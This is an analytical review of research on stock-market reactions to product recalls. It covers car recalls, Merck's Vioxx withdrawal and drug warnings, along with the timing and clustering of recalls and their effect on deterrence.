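In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination* (1988), Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly reported that the effect was no longer significant once they removed recalls that coincided with other news about the company. Such overlaps are common. Marcus and Bromiley found that the *Wall Street Journal* carried another story about the same carmaker on 56% of recall days. But removing recalls also makes a real loss harder to detect. If Jarrell and Peltzman had dropped half of theirs, their standard error would have risen from 0.47 to about 0.67 percentage points, and a test would have missed a true loss of 1.6% about a third of the time.

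Marcus and Bromiley's own study raises a different problem. They examined 119 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, including some by American Motors, a smaller carmaker. The carmakers' shares fell significantly over the day before the newspaper story and the day of the story, but then recovered. The next table adds up the daily figures over several windows, with standard errors calculated from the daily noise that Marcus and Bromiley report.

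| Trading days counted | Cumulative abnormal return | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | −0.7% | 0.2 |
| −5 to +5, the window of the 1985 study | −1.1% | 0.6 |
| −1 to +8 | −0.1% | 0.5 |
| −1 to +10 | −0.5% | 0.6 |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the event window ends. Jarrell and Peltzman ended theirs at day 5, and the largest movement in Marcus and Bromiley's data is a 0.62% rise on day 6. Marcus and Bromiley concluded that such a short-lived loss was unlikely to deter anyone.

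That goes further than the data support. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the result for days −1 to +8 is consistent with either no lasting loss or a lasting loss of 1%. There is also no obvious reason for investors to change their minds on the sixth day. Bromiley and Marcus found the same rebound in 1989 using 91 recalls that the newspaper had not foreshadowed in the previous year. But these recalls came from the same four periods, so the two samples must overlap heavily. They acknowledged that the rebound might be an anomaly.

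In the 1988 study, the losses were also concentrated in certain companies and years. On the day of the story, Chrysler's shares fell 1.09% on average and General Motors' only 0.06%. The fall was significant in only two of the four periods, 1972–73 and 1977–78. Marcus and Bromiley suggest that investors worried more about Chrysler because it was at risk of bankruptcy, and more about recalls in general when the regulator was strict. The second explanation fits 1977–78, when NHTSA was recalling more cars than the industry produced, but it fits 1972–73 less well, because carmakers did not have to pay for all the repairs until 1974.

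These patterns are fragile. In the 1989 sample, only the result for 1977–78 remained significant, and in Jarrell and Peltzman's sample, Ford had the clearest loss. Marcus and Bromiley divided 119 recalls among four companies and four periods, which left only seven for Chrysler in 1972–73.

Later research has mostly supported the finding that share prices fall when a recall is announced. Barber and Darrough (1996), who studied Japanese and American carmakers, found significantly negative returns. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* also finds a significant fall, using 1,460 recalls in many industries that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall across so many recalls, but an average over many industries may not apply to carmakers.

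A small percentage fall in a company's share price can mean a serious loss on the recalled product. Jovanovic makes this point about several studies of recall returns, including Rupp's 2004 paper on what makes a car recall costly. Most companies sell more than one product. If the recalled model accounts for a tenth of a carmaker's value, a 1% fall in the share price equals 10% of what the model was worth.

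### Rivals and the largest scandals

Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also hurt competitors, whose shares fell about two-thirds as much as the recalling company's. General Motors lost more around its rivals' recalls (1.59%) than around its own (0.97%). Rivals gained an insignificant 0.64% around recalls in 1967–74 but lost 2.40% in 1975–81. The industry's general decline cannot explain the later loss, because carmakers' shares lost only about 0.5% in comparable periods without a recall.

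Investors may have taken each recall as a sign that the regulator was getting tougher on all carmakers. Or some buyers may have switched to imported cars. Jarrell and Peltzman had no share prices for foreign carmakers, so their results would not have shown a gain for Toyota or Nissan. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* found that rivals' shares rose in the short term, so the fall in rivals' shares in the 1970s is not a general rule about recalls.

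A few cases are far worse than any of these averages. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests, and its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, roughly twenty times the average loss in the 1985 study. Shares in other European carmakers fell too. These are raw falls rather than abnormal returns, but the difference hardly matters for Volkswagen, whose fall was far too large to be ordinary noise. That fall is a poor measure of what a recall costs, however, because investors were also learning that the company had deceived regulators, and they had to allow for fines and weaker demand for diesel cars.

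A company with a good safety record seems to have more to lose from a recall. According to a 2014 comparison that Jovanovic quotes, Toyota's 2009 recall for unintended acceleration badly hurt its image because buyers expected so much of the brand, while General Motors had less of a reputation to lose. General Motors later paid a $900 million fine over faulty ignition switches. Jovanovic also cites Rhee and Haunschild (2006), who found that recalls reduced sales more for highly rated carmakers than for poorly rated ones.

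### From a loss to a deterrent

Jarrell and Peltzman asked whether information about defects could discourage companies from selling faulty products, and concluded that the market provides "considerable" deterrence. Shareholders lose more than the direct cost of a recall, so anyone who thinks the penalty is too small would have to show that defects harm consumers very badly.

Butters agreed that the incentive was probably strong, but doubted that the study could show whether it was strong enough. If shareholders lose money because they expect lawsuits from injured drivers, a larger loss also suggests larger injuries, so the penalty may be no closer to matching the harm. He also distinguished the cost of a recall from the cost of a defect. If a regulator ordered recalls at random, they could be very expensive for shareholders and still give companies no reason to build better cars. And because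 all of these recalls took place under federal safety regulation, we can't tell from them how investors would respond to defects if there were no regulator.

Bromiley and Marcus turned the distinction between recalls and defects into a calculation. For a company that cares only about average profit, the expected gain from selling a defective car is

G = I − P × C

where I is the extra income from selling the defective car instead of a sound one, P is the probability of a recall, and C is what the recall costs. They applied this to the Pinto, a small Ford car with a dangerous fuel tank. An investigation by NHTSA in 1978 linked the fault to 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. Correcting it before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car.

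For 1.5 million cars, in 1981 dollars, they estimated that Ford saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million by not correcting the tank and earned $12.4 million to $20.1 million by launching the car sooner. Legal liabilities cost it $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Pairing low estimates with low and high with high, they calculated a net gain of $5.3 million to $21.0 million if no recall followed. Combining the low savings and earnings with the high legal bill instead gives a loss of $4.7 million, in which case the threat of lawsuits alone would have been enough to deter Ford.

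They put the direct cost of the recall at $33.8 million to $150.8 million. At that cost, selling the defective car would have looked profitable to managers who thought the chance of a recall was below a threshold of between 3.5% and 62%, depending on which estimates are right. If shareholders instead lost $200 a car, as Jarrell and Peltzman's average implies, the recall would have cost them $300 million and the threshold would fall to between 2% and 7%. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the residual loss is real and permanent, and just as much on whether managers expect the regulator to find the defect.

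### What managers can learn from single cases

Even a real loss may not influence managers who never notice it. According to Marcus and Bromiley, a manager who averages over all companies and years will see that share prices fall around the announcement, but one who looks only at a particular company or period may see nothing, unless the company is Chrysler or the year is 1977. They add that most managers are involved in only a few recalls during their careers and may judge the market's reaction from those.

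Such managers could easily conclude that investors do not care about recalls. Only two of the 119 recalls produced a significant fall in the two-day window, about as many as chance would produce. Shares beat their normal return in 39.5% of cases. If a manager remembers three recalls and the outcomes are independent, there is a 35% chance that shares beat their normal return in at least two of them, which might even lead the manager to think that investors had rewarded the company.

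Marcus and Bromiley support this with an interview from a 1983 book by Fisse and Braithwaite. In it, a financial officer at Ford recalled that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case, but rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. He concluded that the share price was an unreliable guide to the company's performance. He was largely right about single days, for the statistical reasons given earlier, but it doesn't follow that defects cost shareholders nothing.

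This argument is strongest if the share price itself is supposed to be the deterrent. As Butters noted, Jarrell and Peltzman instead used the share price to estimate real costs, such as lost sales and legal payments, that the company would have to bear in any case. Managers can see those costs in the accounts without running an event study. But the costs may come years after the decision that caused them, and if investors overreacted, some of the costs they expected will never come.

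### Whether recalls make later cars safer

Even large losses for shareholders may be too small to make companies put enough effort into quality. In Jovanovic's model, customers cannot observe that effort, so they judge a company by the time since its last recall. The company's value rises while nothing goes wrong and drops when it recalls a product. He estimates that the market achieves only 26% of the best possible welfare, even with shareholders losing six times the direct cost of a recall. Reaching the best outcome would take a tax on each recall equal to about 60% of the average company's value, with a regular subsidy to keep companies in business.

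These figures depend heavily on Jovanovic's assumption about how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. He shows that under an extreme alternative, the market would do as well as possible without any tax. His model at least shows that we cannot tell from a ratio of six, or even twelve, whether deterrence is adequate.

The model also predicts that companies are least careful just after a recall, because they have already lost their reputation and a second recall would do them little further harm. The available evidence suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, used 459 yearly observations of car makes from 27 manufacturers between 1995 and 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and recalls, partly because reliability improved.

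The pattern is encouraging, but investors may have had little to do with it. Engineers may have learned from the defect, or the regulator may have watched the company more closely. Some improvement would probably have happened anyway, because a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. To show that the stock market contributed, researchers would have to compare recalls with similar defects and numbers of cars, and find that carmakers improved more after the ones that cost shareholders more.

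## Judging the reaction to drug withdrawals and warnings

A carmaker can usually replace a faulty part and go on selling the car, but if a medicine itself causes heart attacks, the company may have to stop selling it for good. The company may have spent ten to fifteen years developing the drug (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018, *Product recalls*), and it has only until the patent expires to earn back most of the cost.

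A single drug can also account for much of a company's value. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. The drug had brought in 11% of the company's sales in 2003, and losing it threatened to cut 2004 profit by about 20%, according to Zhang (2006), in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*. Because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens drugs before they go on sale, serious hazards are rarer than faulty car parts and probably surprise investors more. The agency's decisions also give researchers more events to study. Hingorani, Shastri and Shastri (1994), in *Product Regulation and Stock Prices*, found that shares rose when the FDA approved a product and fell when it refused one or announced a recall.

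A drug recall is often much less serious than a withdrawal. In 2017 Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some bottles of Eliquis, which prevents blood clots, after a customer found tablets of the wrong strength in one of them, but the drug stayed on sale. An average that mixes recalls like this with withdrawals will understate the cost of a withdrawal.

### Average losses from recalls, withdrawals and warnings

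In percentage terms, the drug recalls in Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 study cost shareholders nearly four times as much as the car recalls. Subtracting the direct cost leaves a residual loss of 5.6%. If a drug leaves the market for good, this residual includes the profits the drug would have earned as well as lost reputation.

Some of the market's reaction may also come from a higher discount rate. According to Zhang, a 1987 paper by Marcus, Swidler and Zivney suggested that a recall makes a company's shares riskier, so investors discount all its future profits more heavily. Even a small increase matters, since raising the rate from 8% to 8.5% lowers the value of a constant yearly profit by 5.9%.

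*Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) covers withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. Shareholders lost significantly both when reports of adverse reactions appeared and when the company withdrew the drug. Smaller companies lost more, as one would expect if a single drug makes up more of their value. Losses were lower for drugs with substitutes, perhaps because such drugs earn less.

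Ahmed and colleagues also found that shareholders lost more when a company gave up a drug late in clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. A drug still in trials has no customers to lose and relatively few patients who could sue, so most of that loss must be profit that investors had expected. In 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb lost 23% of its value, or $30 billion, over Vanlev, a blood-pressure drug in the last stage of trials. Johnson & Johnson lost 11%, or about $10 billion, over Propulsid, a heartburn drug that patients were already taking.

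Warnings can be expensive too. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* (Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, 2011) studied safety advisories, in which the FDA tells doctors and patients about a risk. Shares in the affected companies fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five, according to a summary quoted in Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug*. Investors should need only a day or two to absorb a public notice, so the extra eight points on the fourth and fifth days are suspicious and could have come from a few companies with other bad news. The companies also promoted the drugs less to doctors over the next six months, so their own response to the warning may have caused some of the lost sales.

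### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

Merck announced on September 30, 2004 that it was withdrawing Vioxx. In a trial of 2,600 patients, those taking the drug had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo, beginning after 18 months of treatment. Merck's shares had closed at $45.07 the day before. They opened at $33.40 and closed at $33.00, so nearly all of the day's fall had happened by the first trade.

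Rotthoff (2007), in *Product Liability Litigation*, estimated a loss of $26.8 billion, or 26.8% of the company's value, by multiplying the $12.07 drop in Merck's share price by 2.22 billion shares. His regressions imply that the shares ordinarily moved by about 1.8% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, so the margin of error is roughly $3.6 billion in either direction, which is small for a single event. The full loss may have been larger, because investors already knew something about the risk. In an earlier trial, 2.7% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks or similar events, compared with 1.2% on an older painkiller, and Merck had added a precaution to the label in 2002.

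Taking back the drug, writing off unsold inventory and running the withdrawal cost Merck $726 million, or $553 million after tax. Shareholders lost 48 times the after-tax cost. That ratio is nearly useless as a measure of reputational damage, because shareholders also lost the future profits from Vioxx, which had sales of $2.5 billion a year and about nine years left on its patent.

To value those lost years, Rotthoff needed the rate at which investors discounted Merck's profits, which he inferred from another event. In January 2005 a court cut ten years from Merck's patent protection on the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, and the company lost $7 billion in value that day. A discount rate of 13.2% makes the lost Fosamax profits worth $7 billion. At the same rate, with $2 billion of profit a year, Vioxx had been worth $11.5 billion. If investors had already put Merck's chance of losing the Fosamax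 case at 25%, the estimate for Vioxx rises to $14.0 billion.

Zhang put the lost Vioxx profits at only $4.5 billion. Rotthoff's figure may be too high because he counted 80% of sales as profit, which is the margin before marketing and tax. Zhang also estimated that Merck would lose $2.0 billion in profit on its other drugs, assuming their sales would fall as those of one of Bayer's antibiotics did after Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol. The table applies the same recall cost to both Rotthoff's and Zhang's estimates.

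| Part of the $26.8 billion loss | Rotthoff | Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall cost after tax | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Lost profits on Vioxx | $11.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Lost profits on Merck's other drugs | Not separated | $2.0 billion |
| Left for lawsuits and everything else | $14.7 billion | $19.7 billion |

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims (Merck 2007). It had also set aside $1.6 billion for its legal defense by the end of 2006. The total is about $6.5 billion, or $4.9 billion after tax at the rate Merck's recall costs imply. The final bill was somewhat higher because Merck still had to defend claims outside the settlement. Even after allowing $14.0 billion for lost Vioxx profits, investors had cut Merck's market value by another $12.2 billion for lawsuits and everything else. They seem to have greatly overestimated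 the legal bill, unless they expected very large losses elsewhere, such as from slower approvals for Merck's next drugs.

One analyst's forecast suggests that the error lay more in the expected size of each settlement than in the number of claims. In December 2004 Richard Evans of Sanford C. Bernstein estimated that the lawsuits could cost as much as $38 billion, assuming 58,000 heart attacks and an average settlement of $659,000. Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007) reported 47,000 plaintiffs, which works out to about $103,000 each.

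His pessimism was reasonable at the time. Six million Americans had taken the diet drugs that Wyeth withdrew in 1997, and Wyeth eventually set aside $21.1 billion for the claims, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation*. Twenty million had taken Merck's Vioxx. But Merck fought the cases one at a time, and by the time it settled, it had won 12 and lost five, Drug Store News reported.

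That is a success rate of 71%, and Rotthoff had calculated from the first day's fall in Merck's share price that investors expected 72%. The match is mostly luck, because his result depends heavily on what he assumed, which was 10,000 cases and a payment of $5 million for each one Merck lost. With payments of $3 million, the same fall implies a 53% chance of winning, and with $20 million it implies 93%.

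### Punishing the hazard or punishing the withdrawal

Merck disclosed the trial result and the withdrawal together, so the $26.8 billion covers both. Let V be the company's value before the news, H its value if the hazard becomes public but the drug stays on sale with a stronger warning, and W its value if the hazard becomes public and the company withdraws the drug. Then

V − W = (V − H) + (H − W)

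An event study estimates only the sum of two penalties, one for the drug's hazard and one for withdrawing the drug. Merck's market value fell from $100 billion to $73.2 billion, but nobody observed what it would have been if Merck had kept selling the drug with a warning. If it would have been $78 billion, the withdrawal cost shareholders $4.8 billion. If further sales would have led to so many more lawsuits that it would have been $68 billion, the withdrawal saved them $5.2 billion.

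Keeping Vioxx on sale was a real alternative. In February 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 in favor of allowing its sale despite the risk. That vote was one of several news events that moved Merck's shares after the withdrawal. The table gives the raw one-day changes Rotthoff collected, along with those for Pfizer, which sold the rival painkillers Celebrex and Bextra.

| Date | News | Merck | Pfizer |
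| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 30, 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx | −26.8% | +1.4% |
| November 1, 2004 | *Wall Street Journal* reports that Merck executives had worried about heart risks in the 1990s | −9.7% | −0.5% |
| February 18, 2005 | FDA panel supports sales of all three drugs | +13.0% | +6.9% |
| August 19, 2005 | Merck loses the first trial | −7.7% | −1.3% |
| November 3, 2005 | Merck wins the second trial | +3.8% | +1.3% |

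Vioxx was already off the market when Merck's shares fell in November 2004 and August 2005, so those falls reflect investors' revised estimates of what the hazard would cost, not a penalty for the withdrawal. In the August trial, a Texas jury awarded a widow $253 million, though state law did not allow her to collect most of it. Merck still lost $5.1 billion in value that day, or about $510,000 for each of the 10,000 cases Rotthoff assumed. The hazard clearly mattered a great deal to investors, but these later falls don't show how they would have reacted to a warning instead of a withdrawal in September 2004.

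Researchers could better separate investors' reaction to a withdrawal from their reaction to the hazard if the hazard became public well before the company decided what to do. Ahmed and colleagues found losses at both stages, but the second loss is not necessarily a penalty for the withdrawal itself. A company knows more about its drug than investors do, so withdrawing it may convince them that the hazard is worse than the published reports suggested.

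Better evidence would come from cases where several companies sell the same drug and face the same reports of harm, but some withdraw it and others only strengthen the warning. The difference between their abnormal returns would estimate the second bracket if the companies depended equally on the drug and had no private information about it. Researchers would also need to follow the lawsuits for years to check whether the companies that kept selling the drug later lost what they had saved.

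Kim (2023), in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, studied American drug recalls from 2012 to 2017. Kim measured the time between the first report of an adverse reaction and the recall, then compared the slowest fifth of recalls with the fastest fifth. The slow companies' shares did worse than the fast companies' by 7.01 percentage points over the 30 days after the recall, and by 13.12 points over 60 days. There was no significant difference before the recall.

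If investors mainly disliked recalls themselves, the quick companies should have lost about as much as the slow ones. But this comparison of returns does not hold the drug constant, so the slow companies may have had more dangerous products. An adverse-reaction report also does not prove that the drug caused the harm, so some companies that look slow may have had no reason to act sooner. The result fits the finding by Bernon and colleagues, in a sample of 296 recalls across several industries, that the loss depended on how hazardous the product was.

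Rotthoff asked whether Merck's shareholders would have done better if the company had withdrawn Vioxx in late 2000. He valued the profits from the extra four years of sales at $12.7 billion, and the lawsuits and lost reputation at $15.3 billion, so waiting cost shareholders $2.6 billion. But the $15.3 billion reflected investors' fears in 2004. If we instead use the $6.5 billion Merck spent on the settlement and legal defense, waiting was profitable unless the damage to its reputation exceeded $6.2 billion. Legal costs may have given Merck much less reason to withdraw Vioxx early than the fall in its share price suggested.

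### When rivals gain and when they lose

A withdrawal leaves customers looking for another drug, but it may also make doctors doubt similar drugs. The change in a rival's value is roughly

sP − dR

where P is the value of the profits the withdrawn drug would have earned, s is the share of them that the rival captures, R is the value of the rival's own drugs of the same type, and d is the fraction by which investors mark those drugs down. Suppose P is $10 billion, s is 30% and R is $20 billion. The rival gains $1 billion if d is 10% and loses $1 billion if d is 20%. If P is only $1 billion, a d of 1.5% is enough to cancel the gain.

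Zhang found some support for this in sales data. Rivals gained sales after the withdrawals of Baycol and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which had 26% of its class (drugs that work in a similar way). Rivals appeared to lose sales after three smaller withdrawals, with the largest brands generally losing most. Zhang attributed the difference to the size of the withdrawn drug. But Baycol and the painkiller Duract each had about 3% of their class, and rivals gained after Baycol's withdrawal but apparently lost after Duract's. None of the estimated losses for Duract's individual rivals was significant at the 5% level, so the pattern is weaker than it looks.

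Both effects appeared after the Vioxx withdrawal. Pfizer immediately began advertising Celebrex to people who had taken Vioxx, and its market value rose by $3.2 billion that day, or 1.4%, which is well within ordinary noise. Its shares then fell as investors began to worry that the whole class of drugs raised the risk of heart attacks. When the FDA panel voted 31 to 1 for Celebrex and 17 to 13 for Bextra, Pfizer gained $13.1 billion in a day. Doubts about its own drugs had evidently cost it far more than it gained on the day Merck withdrew Vioxx. Bextra later left the market.

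Studies that average over many recalls differ on which effect is stronger. Ahmed and colleagues found that competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after a withdrawal, and *Product Recalls and Security Prices* also reports short-term gains for rivals. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) instead reports slight losses for rivals in 816 recalls of drugs, cars, food and other products between 2006 and 2010. Rivals did worse when the recalling company did worse. For a particular drug, it is more useful to ask whether its rivals share the cause of the harm. A contaminated batch should send customers to competitors, whereas a side effect of the way the whole class of drugs works should hurt those competitors.

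Rivals can also lose value because investors expect stricter regulation. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) studied drugs recalled around the world shortly before the United States tightened its testing requirements in 1962. Announcements of dangerous side effects lowered share prices across the drug industry. Sales of other drugs did not fall, so doctors and patients had not turned against medicines in general. European drug companies that did little business in the United States did not lose value either, which suggests that investors expected new American rules to be costly to comply with. The recalls of the 1970s and 1980s hurt only the companies that made the drugs. By then the stricter testing rules were in force, so another dangerous drug gave investors less reason to expect new costs for other companies.

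## Testing whether investors punish companies that act early

Merck announced the danger of Vioxx and the end of its sales on the same day, so its share price can't show whether investors objected to the hazard or to the withdrawal. A better test is to compare companies that recall products early with companies that recall them late. If investors punish precaution, the early companies' shares should fall more.

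The best-known study of consumer products found that investors punished companies that acted early. A later study of cars found that investors punished delay instead. Both results may be right, because the two studies compared different things.

### Recalls made before any incident

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied 153 recalls from 1996 to 2007 overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys, furniture and appliances. The sample excludes cars, food and drugs, which other agencies regulate, and private companies, which have no share price. Chen and colleagues sorted the recalls by whether anyone had reported an incident involving the product before the company acted.

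| Timing of the recall | Recalls | Average abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any reported incident | 38 | −0.59% |
| After a reported incident | 115 | +0.10% (not significant) |

For a company worth $10 billion, the difference of 0.69 percentage points is $69 million. Chen and colleagues concluded that stocks did worse after early recalls, regardless of the characteristics of the company and the product.

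Thirty-eight recalls is a small sample for detecting an effect of this size. If two of those companies had each fallen 5% for unrelated reasons, those falls would account for 0.26 of the 0.59 points. With noise of 2% a day and a one-day window, the difference between the two groups would be about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With noise of 1.5%, it would be 2.5 times.

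A recall can also come before the first incident and still be slow. A toymaker that recalls a toy two years after learning of a loose part counts as early if no child has choked on it yet, while one that acts within a week of learning of the fault counts as late if an accident revealed it.

### What investors infer from haste

Chen and colleagues explain their result by arguing that investors treat early action as a signal. Investors can't inspect the product, but they can see that the company acted before anything forced it to, so they infer that its managers must expect very large losses.

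Suppose a company worth $20 billion discovers a defect. Only its engineers know whether the defect is minor or serious. The table shows what each choice would eventually cost shareholders.

| | Recall at once | Wait for a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor defect | $40 million | $20 million |
| Serious defect | $150 million | $400 million |

A company that minimizes its losses recalls at once if the defect is serious and waits if it is minor. Investors who understand this infer from an early recall that the defect is serious, and they lower the company's market value by $150 million, or 0.75%, compared with $20 million, or 0.1%, after a late recall. An event study would find that early recalls cost shareholders more than seven times as much, even though investors are reacting to the defect and not punishing the company for acting early. The company with the serious defect saved $250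 million by acting quickly, and a manager who read the event study as advice to wait would have lost that money.

Suppose some unusually careful companies also recall at once even when the defect is minor. If they make up a quarter of early recalls, investors who can't tell which defects are minor will cut each company's market value by the average cost of an early recall, which is $122.5 million. The careful company's recall costs $40 million, so its market value falls by $82.5 million too much. This is a real penalty for precaution, although it should disappear once investors learn that the defect was minor. A manager who is about to sell shares, or whose bonus depends on this quarter's price, has a reason to avoid the penalty. A company can shrink it by publishing evidence of how serious the defect is, ideally from outside engineers.

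The average return on the day of the recall isn't enough to distinguish these two situations, but later returns might be. If investors mistook careful companies for ones in deep trouble, the shares should recover as the facts come out. If the defects really were serious, the shares should stay down.

Long-run evidence from car recalls is mildly encouraging for companies that act early. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, examined 280 recalls from 2005 to 2015. They measured returns around each announcement and also followed portfolios of companies that had recently made recalls. Starting the recall voluntarily was among the strategies that helped long-term value most, according to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*. But better-run companies may start more recalls voluntarily and also earn more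 for other reasons, and long-run abnormal returns are sensitive to the choice of benchmark.

### Recalls made after an investigation has begun

In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) studied 381 investigations of possible car defects between 1999 and 2012. They found that investors punished carmakers that took longer to recall their cars.

The products differ. A defect in a car can kill, whereas many recalls of household goods concern one cheap item in a large company's range. Investors may see an early recall as wasted money if they think it is unnecessary, which is harder to think about a recall for faulty brakes. But this wouldn't explain why late recalls of consumer goods cost shareholders nothing.

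A better explanation is that investors in the two studies knew different things before the recall. NHTSA announces its investigations, so investors in the 2017 study had heard about the suspected defect and lowered the share price before the carmaker decided what to do. From the recall, they learned mainly how the company was responding. In the 2009 study, investors usually learned about the defect and the response together when a company recalled early. In the terms used for Vioxx, Chen and colleagues measured something close to V − W, the whole loss, while Eilert and colleagues measured something closer to H − W, the part due to the company's response once the hazard was public.

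Late recalls of consumer goods may also have had no measurable effect because investors had already heard of the incidents and the price had already dropped. This explanation works less well for toys than for cars, because American law restricts what the commission may publish about a named product before a recall, so investors often learn of the incidents from the recall notice itself. If a late recall really cost as much as an early one, the average effect would be this close to zero only if investors had been nearly certain in advance that the recall was coming. Some of the difference between early and late recalls therefore probably comes from selection, as in the example, with companies acting fastest on the defects that would cost them most.

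Selection affects the car study too. Companies took longer to issue a recall when the problem was more severe, according to the Darla Moore School of Business (2017), where several of the study's researchers worked. Jayachandran and colleagues had expected the opposite. If investors can see signs of severity that the researchers' measure misses, part of the penalty for delay is a penalty for a worse defect. The cost of the extra repairs is too small to explain the penalty. A carmaker that sells 20,000 faulty cars a month and pays $200 to fix each one adds $4 million to its bill with every month of delay, less than 0.01% of the value of a $50 billion company. Investors must be reacting to something larger, such as lawsuits, a worse defect than they had thought, or doubts about the managers.

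The car study also leaves out carmakers that recall a model before the regulator has opened an investigation. Its results show that a company already under suspicion does better to move quickly, but not how investors treat one that comes forward before it is under suspicion.

Kim's study of drug recalls, which measured delay from the first report of an adverse reaction, also found that slow companies did worse. Investors in China likewise reacted more negatively to passive recalls than to proactive ones, although the samples are small. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* covers 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies between 2002 and 2008.

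On balance, the evidence suggests that investors mark down a company when an early recall reveals a hazard they didn't know about, and mark it down further if it is slow to act on a hazard they already know about. It doesn't show that the company would have done better by keeping the hazard secret.

### The first carmaker to recall

A company can also be early or late relative to its rivals. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. Typically, after 16 days without a recall, one carmaker announced one, and an average of 7.6 more followed over the next 34 days.

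Some bunching would happen even if carmakers ignored one another, since 3,117 recalls over 48 years is one every 5.6 days. To separate it from imitation, Mukherjee and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a model originally developed for events that trigger one another. In simplified form, the expected rate of recalls on day t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ θe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ(t) is the background rate, which depends on such things as how many cars of a model are on the road. The sum runs over recent recalls by other carmakers, made on days tᵢ. Each adds θ to the rate, and the addition fades at a speed set by ω. If the background rate is 0.10 a day and recent recalls have added 0.15, a recall on that day has a 60% chance of being a follower.

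A recall only slightly raises the chance of another on any one day. In a simpler regression, the effect peaked five days after a recall, when the chance of another was 7.7% higher, and little of the effect remained after about two weeks. Shared parts explain only some of the clusters. In 81 of the 266 clusters, at least one follower recalled the same type of component as the leader.

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the share-price reactions. The table gives their average cumulative abnormal returns for several event windows.

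| Trading days counted | First recall in a cluster | Later recalls | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | −0.11% | −0.07% | 0.04 points |
| −1 to +5 | −0.89% | −0.22% | 0.67 points |
| −5 to +10 | −0.44% | −0.17% | 0.27 points |
| −5 to +20 | −0.23% | −0.11% | 0.12 points |
| −5 to +30 | −0.05% | −0.03% | 0.02 points |

The main result of *Hiding in the Herd* is that the leader's penalty is up to 67% larger than the followers'. But in the week after the announcement, leaders lost on average four times as much as followers. The 67% may come from a comparison that adjusts for recall size and other differences. For the average company in the sample, worth $30 billion, 0.67 percentage points is about $200 million.

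The loss also fades within about six weeks. Measured through day 20, the difference between leaders and followers is no longer significant, and by day 30 hardly any loss remains for either group. Marcus and Bromiley found a similar rebound in the 1980s, but it took days rather than weeks.

There is reason to doubt the precision of these figures. Across all recalls, the reported abnormal returns for days −1 to +5 range only from −1.21% to +0.25%. A carmaker's shares often move further than that in one day, so these can't be ordinary abnormal returns for individual recalls. With normal noise of 2% a day, the 0.67-point difference would be about 1.9 times its standard error, but Mukherjee and colleagues report a ratio of 4.35.

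Followers may also have lost more than the table shows. Jarrell and Peltzman found that when a carmaker announced a recall, its rivals' shares fell about two-thirds as much as its own. If the leader's recall persuades investors that other carmakers have defects too, followers lose value that day, and their own recalls later reveal less. An event study of the follower's announcement misses the earlier loss, so part of the apparent benefit of recalling after others may come from the choice of event date.

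### Why companies wait

Managers who believe that the leader pays more have a reason to let a rival go first. Suppose the leader loses L, a follower loses F, and there is a probability r that a rival will announce a recall this month. Keeping the defective product on sale for another month costs the company C in claims and repairs. Recalling now costs L, while waiting one month and then recalling costs

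C + rF + (1 − r)L

on average. Waiting is cheaper if C is less than r(L − F). With L − F at $200 million and r at 20%, the company waits as long as another month of the defect costs it less than $40 million. Every carmaker with a hidden defect can make the same calculation, so all of them may wait. Once one finally acts, the others have nothing left to wait for. The model by Mukherjee and colleagues also assumes that a follower's penalty grows with the time since the leader's recall, which gives followers a reason to announce quickly, and this produces clusters.

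*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015 and found that recalling after a competitor helped a company's performance, but that each further delay helped less. It also found that recalling first benefited sales, which seems to be the leader's one advantage. Customers may give the first company some credit for candor, or they may have forgotten its recall by the time rivals announce theirs.

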